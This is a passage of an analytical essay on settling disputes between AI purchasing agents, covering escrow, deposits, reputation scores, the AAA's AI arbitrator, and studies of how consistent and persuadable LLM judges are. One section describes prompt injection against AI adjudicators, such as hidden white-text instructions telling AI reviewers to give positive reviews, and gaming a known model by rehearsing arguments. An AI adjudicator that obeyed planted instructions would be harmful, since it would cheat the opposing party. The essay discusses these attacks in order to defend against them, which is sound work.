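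*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a rival proposal from a year earlier, sets out message formats for filing a claim, answering it, submitting evidence and issuing an award. The agents file the disputes themselves. In one example, an agent claims $5,000 because a service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond, a kind of breach that software can measure. The draft leaves fees to each dispute provider and enforcement to national law, so it is more a shared filing system than a way to collect payment.

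Kotecha works for Consulate, which offered the first service built on the protocol. The draft expired in April 2026. It refers to a "Federal Dispute Act", apparently because someone replaced "arbitration" with "dispute" throughout, including in the name of the Federal Arbitration Act.

Letting agents file would save time on tiny claims, but Stone's restriction is still safer for now because requiring a person to approve each filing gives some protection against the mass claims that cheap agents make possible.

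### Deposits, insurance and exclusion

If the money has already gone to the seller, a deposit can provide something to collect from. Suppose a dishonest supplier sells worthless files for A, and buyers catch it and win a full refund with probability q. If it also forfeits a deposit D each time, cheating stops being profitable when

D ≥ (1 − q)A ÷ q.

For the $900 set, the deposit has to be $900 if half of the buyers would catch the problem, and $3,600 if only a fifth would. The supplier must also set money aside for each open deal, because a single $3,600 deposit shared by 300 buyers would pay only four of them in full. A buyer's agent should ask how much of the deposit is already committed to other deals.

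Insurance ties up less of an honest seller's money. If 1% of $900 sales lead to a full refund, the expected loss is $9 a sale, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. Losses are easiest to insure when they are independent, as with house fires in different cities. A faulty model update would cause many losses at once, so an insurer would need to cap its total payments, and a buyer could find that the cover had run out. The insurer will also insist on conditions like those of American Express, because a principal with full cover has little reason to write careful instructions.

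Reputation is an even cheaper means of enforcement. Visa has introduced an Agent Score and an Agentic Directory, according to Digital Watch's *Visa expands AI and stablecoin tools for programmable commerce*. Suresh describes a similar score that would combine an agent's average order, return rate and chargeback rate across many merchants. That would help merchants spot abuse, but it could also penalize honest complaints. If the manufacturer's agent got a lower score for returning badly labelled photographs, the manufacturer would have a reason not to complain about the next set. A fair score would exclude complaints that the buyer won.

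A bad score or a ban works only if the offender can't easily start again under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, traders have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, because any of them may have cheated before under another name. Honest newcomers therefore get worse terms until they have a record.

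A new cryptocurrency wallet is free, but tying each agent to a registered company raises the cost of starting over to perhaps a few hundred dollars, plus some paperwork. That would deter someone who cheats on $40 batches, but not someone who has just sold a bad collection for $90,000. Payment companies partly address this problem by keeping records on owners. When an acquirer drops a shop for serious misconduct, it reports the shop and its owners' names to a Mastercard database that other acquirers check, and the entry stays there for five years. A ban on an agent should likewise apply to the people behind its company.

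Whom the ban covers matters just as much. If Visa disqualifies an agent platform, every customer of that platform loses the service, including those whose agents behaved well. If it bans only one agent, the principal can set up another on the same platform within minutes. Banning the principal is usually the fairest option, unless the platform caused the problem.

### Who corrects a wrong payout?

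A private system that moves money automatically will sometimes send it to the wrong party. Card networks are fairly good at correcting this, because the banks remain in the network and it can debit either of them again. The money can go back and forth several times until the last deadline passes.

A blockchain program can't take a payment back. Polymarket's users lost their money even though the company thought the answer was wrong. Stone's protocol allows an appeal within 12 hours for small deals and 48 hours for large ones, after which the result is final. But the draft doesn't clearly require the payout to wait for the appeal. If the escrow pays the supplier an hour after the ruling and the manufacturer wins its appeal the next morning, there may be nothing left to refund. Any such system should hold the money until the appeal period ends.

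Twelve hours is also a very short time in which to appeal. A ruling issued at six on a Friday evening in Munich would become final before anyone at the manufacturer had read it. An agent could file the appeal, but only if the principal had authorised it in advance.

After that, only a court can help. Most legal systems let someone recover money that another person received without a legal basis, so the manufacturer could sue the supplier in Singapore for a mistaken payout. It would face the costs described earlier, and it would recover nothing if the money had gone to an anonymous wallet. The system's operator is much easier to pursue. It knows its own rules, has the records, and could have tested the software, so its terms should oblige it to repay the loser from its own funds whenever it misapplied those rules, for instance by counting a deadline wrongly or paying the wrong address. The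 operator can't reasonably guarantee that every judgment about a gear tooth is right, so the loser needs to be able to appeal those judgments to a different decision-maker while the money is still in escrow.

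## Can an AI system decide the dispute?

An arbitrator who charges $300 an hour would bill the full value of a $40 dispute in eight minutes. An AI model can read both agents' messages, the supplier's terms and a sample of the photographs for probably less than a dollar. For the trial batch, the realistic choice is therefore between a decision by software and no decision. eBay's software decided simple refund claims, but a language model can also consider an argument about whether "sales are final" covers goods that don't match their description.

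The better AI models seem good enough to decide small claims if the loser can ask a person to review the decision and the system already holds the money. Using them is riskier when the winner will need a foreign court to enforce the decision.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The AAA (2025) launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that need no hearing. It trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 of its construction cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes roughly these steps:

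1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The system summarises them, and the party corrects any mistakes.
3. The system writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment on it.
4. The system analyses the issues for a human arbitrator, who gives feedback on the analysis.
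5. The system drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

The parties never see the analysis or the draft award. The AAA says a human always decides the case, but under its rules the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision" that the human then reviews. How much the human decides depends on how often the arbitrator changes the draft, and the AAA's published results don't include this, only time and money. The AAA could measure the draft's influence by having some arbitrators reach their own decision before they see it, then comparing the two.

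The AAA was already giving those results, 20% to 25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%, in October 2025, before the launch. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The savings therefore seem to come from tests, and real cases may turn out differently.

The AAA has since opened the system to commercial disputes. The German purchase might now qualify by subject, but at launch the AAA left cross-border cases to a later phase. With the flat fee of $2,500, the break-even chance, C ÷ (A + C), is 8% for the $30,000 claim, compared with 23% under the ICDR's ordinary procedure. For a $900 claim it is still 74%, because the fee has to pay for a human's work. Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's president, said in the AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that disputes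 between agents may need new procedures, which AI would help the AAA build.

Other institutions have been more cautious. JAMS, an American competitor, offers AI transcription and has issued guidelines for cases about AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. A startup went further in 2025 with Arbitrus, a service meant to arbitrate without a human decision-maker, but it is unclear whether any court would enforce its awards.

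### AI models and human judges on the same cases

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions of the file contained a precedent for upholding the conviction and others a precedent for reversing it. The defendant was remorseful in some versions and openly contemptuous of the court in others, a difference with no legal relevance. The judges gave the precedent little weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done in the same experiment.

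The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is closer to a commercial case because it is about which jurisdiction's law applies. A woman suffered $750,000 of non-economic harm, such as pain and disfigurement, in a car accident. Kansas law capped damages for such harm at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. Sixty-one federal judges had to choose between the two laws. Some sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both people lived.

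The judges chose the legally correct answer 52% of the time. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on the same files 200 times, 25 times for each of eight versions, and it was correct every time. It was also correct every time when they told it in the prompt that it was part of an experiment. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each.

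This doesn't prove that GPT-5 is twice as good as a judge. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard allows only one answer, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been legitimate. Other errors may have been deliberate. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation.

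Two companies arguing over a no-refund term mostly want their contract read predictably, so a judge that strictly follows the rules suits them. Such a judge suits a consumer less well if the rules treat him harshly and he needs one who will look for a way around them.

A model can also be consistently wrong, and running it more times doesn't correct that kind of mistake. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the two people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

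### Persuasion and the order of arguments

The parties in those experiments had fixed briefs. In a real dispute, each side will use the best AI advocate it can get, and a good adjudicator has to consider the arguments without simply favoring the side that writes better.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether the quality of advocacy affects how AI judges decide, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each choosing between arguments by two different advocates. The advocates were assigned sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if quality made no difference. The researchers also sometimes swapped the order of the parties and their arguments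 to see whether the result changed.

| Model acting as judge | Cases the stronger advocate won, in the most uneven pairing | Results that changed when the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 87% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

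The second column shows that GPT-5 nano's decisions were close to random, so its first-column result is weak evidence that it was the most independent judge. The large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did much better in the second column. Still, a company with a weak advocate would have reason to complain if a stronger advocate won two times out of three whichever side it argued. Senior judges had split on these cases, so a good argument should matter more in them than in a routine claim. The order test covered only models, so it doesn't show that human judges would be more consistent.

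Posner and Saran cite research by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which earlier models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, often gave different answers even when the legal question was exactly the same. The least consistent did so on up to half of the questions. In Suttle and Lillis's test, the large models from the same three companies gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time when they saw a case without arguments. Newer models are probably even more consistent, but a platform should measure the consistency of the model it uses.

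A platform can catch many unstable decisions by running each case twice, with the parties in opposite order, and sending it to a person if the answers differ. If each run costs 50 cents, a quarter of an hour of a person's time costs $75, and 11% of cases need it, the average cost is

2 × 0.50 + 0.11 × 75 = $9.25.

That is cheap for a $900 purchase but nearly a quarter of the price of the $40 batch. Routine cases should need a person less often. Relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence would be less sensible. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), a study of whether AI judges change their verdicts when the language changes, records its four models' confidence but does not use it as evidence, because the scores are not comparable between model families.

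Asking the same model to reconsider is also a poor form of appeal, because if the model gives way easily, every losing party should complain. When Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only an argument against its original answer, it changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials. When they also showed it that answer and presented the argument as a reply, it changed its answer in 55% to 66%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in no more than 11% of trials.

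### When a party tries to influence the model

An AI adjudicator is vulnerable to prompt injection, just as a purchasing agent is, because the parties supply nearly everything it reads. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. Some of the instructions were in white text on a white background. A supplier could hide a similar instruction in its terms or in one of the photographs.

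The platform can reduce this risk by converting documents to plain text, showing each side everything the other submits, and using a separate model to look for planted instructions. It should also rule against any party that planted them, since otherwise a failed attempt carries no penalty.

Rehearsal is harder to prevent because it can look like ordinary preparation. A company that knows which model will decide can test 50 versions of its argument on that model and submit the one that wins most often. Its opponent may not have thought of this, or may have a worse advocate to start with. The AAA offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding outcome based on its own submission and uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. This could help parties settle, but repeated use would show them which wording works. To make rehearsal less effective, a platform could choose the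 deciding model at random from several after both sides have filed.

### If a party's agent runs on the adjudicator's model

Suppose the German agent and the adjudicator both run on one company's model, and the Singapore agent runs on another's. The supplier has several reasons to object. One is that a model may prefer writing that resembles its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. Those models are old and the texts were not legal arguments, so the effect on a dispute today could be much smaller.

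The adjudicator may also share the German agent's blind spots, just as two agents from one provider can misread a price in the same way. If both parties use the adjudicator's model, neither has an advantage in style, but all three may still make the same mistake.

The provider may also have a stake in the outcome. If the manufacturer blames its agent for accepting the no-refund term, a finding that the agent made an obvious error could lead to a claim against the company whose model is deciding the case. A human arbitrator with such a connection would have to disclose it and would probably have to withdraw.

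The simplest solution is to require each party to name its agent's model when it files, then choose an adjudicator from a company that supplies neither side. If that isn't possible, two models from different companies could decide each case separately, and a person could decide the cases where they disagree.

### Must an arbitrator be human?

Most arbitration statutes date from before anyone had to ask, and they differ in how clearly they answer.

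| Seat | What the law provides | Could software be the only arbitrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | An arbitrator must be a natural person with legal capacity | No |
| France | An arbitrator must be a natural person, but this rule is for domestic cases and does not extend to international ones | Not in a domestic case; unclear in an international one |
| Germany and Singapore | Both follow UNCITRAL's model arbitration law, which requires a "person" to disclose conflicts and an arbitrator to sign the award | Probably not |
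| England | An arbitrator's authority is personal and ends on death | Probably not |
| United States | The Federal Arbitration Act does not specify | Unclear |

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't easily qualify as the "person" these laws refer to. It also can't sign an award in any ordinary sense or be liable for misconduct. Companies that want an award enforceable abroad should therefore appoint a named human, even if software handles most of the case. The AAA's system already meets this requirement.

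### Arbitrators who used AI without telling anyone

A human arbitrator's signature does little to protect an award if the arbitrator left the reasoning to a chatbot. James LaPaglia, a customer of the video-game store Steam, accused his arbitrator of this after losing an AAA arbitration against Steam's owner, Valve. Reynolds recounts in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over Christmas and New Year. According to Esports Legal News (2025), LaPaglia argued that an arbitrator who outsources the decision to AI exceeds his authority, just as he would by letting an unqualified stranger decide the case.

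The federal court in California never ruled on that argument. It dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the case raised no question of federal law and less than $75,000 was at stake, according to Bloomberg Government. *LaPaglia v. Valve* is therefore not authority for or against AI-written awards, but it shows that someone challenging a small award may struggle to find a US federal court with jurisdiction.

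The Quebec Superior Court considered the question four months later, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026), and annulled an arbitral award on 22 April. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim, citing three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed. He had also cited a real decision that did not support his point, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, and says the court allows AI to assist with the decision but not to drive it.

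The invented sources made this an easy case. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that using AI was not in itself the reason for the annulment. A case would be harder if an arbitrator pasted both briefs into a chatbot and signed a fluent, accurate answer. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* points out that it isn't clear how anyone could detect this. The losing party could only suspect it, for example because a long award was produced very quickly.

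Guidance for arbitrators is meant to prevent this through disclosure. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, published a guideline in 2025 that lets arbitrators regulate the use of AI in a case and requires them to keep their independent judgment. It includes a model agreement in which the parties can state how much AI they will accept. Stockholm's arbitration institute advised arbitrators in 2024 not to delegate decisions to AI, and Vienna's published a note in 2025 that recommends checking AI tools before using them. An ICC task force was still working on the subject in February 2026, according to Faegre Drinker.

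Most of this guidance assumes a human arbitrator who uses AI as a tool, so it is less useful to two companies whose contract calls for an AI decision. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a set of slides that the AAA's chief technology officer prepared for UNCITRAL, names consent, transparency and accountability as the issues to address. It adds that "the goal is not to automate justice", but automation is a reasonable goal for a $40 dispute.

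### Would a court abroad enforce an AI-written award?

No court seems to have decided whether to enforce a foreign award that both parties knew AI would write. Under article V of the New York Convention, enforcement would depend heavily on what the parties agreed to. If the supplier accepted the AAA's AI rules, it would have little basis to object later that AI prepared a draft. If the parties agreed to ordinary arbitration and the arbitrator secretly used a chatbot to decide, the supplier could object that this was not the agreed procedure.

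The supplier could also argue that it had no real chance to present its case. That argument would be weak if the supplier had corrected the system's summary of its submissions and a named arbitrator had read them. It would be much stronger if the system had cut off half of a long document without warning. The human arbitrator should therefore keep a short record of what she read and changed. A public policy objection seems less likely to succeed against an award that a human reviewed, though a court might accept it if no human had reviewed the award.

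Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation generally gives individuals a right not to be subject to important decisions made only by software. Where an exception applies, such as explicit consent, they can usually still ask for a human to intervene. The retired machinist in Stuttgart could rely on Article 22 if a refund decision counts as important enough, but the German manufacturer could not, because the right belongs only to individuals. The EU's AI Act also classes some AI systems for deciding disputes as high-risk and will require human oversight of them once its rules for high-risk systems apply.

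If no human takes part in the decision, the parties should probably not call the result an award. They can instead agree in their contract to be bound by the system's finding, as companies do when they let an outside expert set a price. The winner can't use the New York Convention to enforce such a finding and would have to sue for breach of contract. But if an escrow holder has agreed to follow the finding, the winner can get the money without going to court.

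### AI first, with a human on appeal

The best argument for this arrangement is that the manufacturer would otherwise get no decision on its smaller claims. A model can answer within minutes, give reasons and interpret a term the same way for every buyer. A person then reviews only the cases where the loser thinks something went wrong. Some evidence also suggests that people are good at this review. *AR-BENCH* (2026), a test of finding and correcting errors in court judgments, reports that people did far better than the models on a sample of 150 cases.

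Suppose an appeal to a person costs $75, which the loser of the appeal pays. For the $900 claim, appealing makes sense if the chance of success is above 75 ÷ 975, or about 8%. For the $40 claim, the chance has to be above 65%, so most parties who lose the first decision won't appeal, even though they have the right to.

The best argument against AI decisions is that a model deciding every small dispute would repeat its mistakes. If it misreads a term, it gets thousands of cases wrong, rather than the one a human arbitrator would, and hardly any of the losers will appeal. Selling agents would soon learn which wording the model misreads in their favor and use it in every offer. A platform can reduce this risk by including decisions nobody appealed in its random audits, and by reopening similar cases when an audit reveals a pattern. Without those checks, AI decisions could be worse than no decisions,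 because people would mistake a systematic error for the result of a fair hearing.

The German purchase also requires someone to judge photographs, which none of the experiments above tested. The manufacturer wants labelled images to train inspection software, presumably because existing software can't recognise these defects well enough. A general AI model deciding the dispute may be no better at telling a crack from a scratch.

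It doesn't have to be very good, though. Suppose every image shows either a crack or a scratch, and the model misjudges one image in ten at random. If the supplier's labels were 99% accurate, as promised, the model would disagree with about three of a random 30. If a third of the labels were wrong, it would disagree with about

30 × (0.333 × 0.9 + 0.667 × 0.1) ≈ 11.

The difference is large enough to decide a $900 claim. The platform could estimate the model's error rate beforehand on images with agreed answers, but its mistakes may not be random. If the model calls every faint scratch a crack, it could reject a good set, and a person on appeal would have to notice why.

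For the $90,000 collection, saving a few thousand dollars on the decision-maker is not worth this risk. A human arbitrator should decide that case, with an expert to examine the photographs. The arbitrator can still use a model to organise the messages and draft the award, as long as both companies have agreed in writing.
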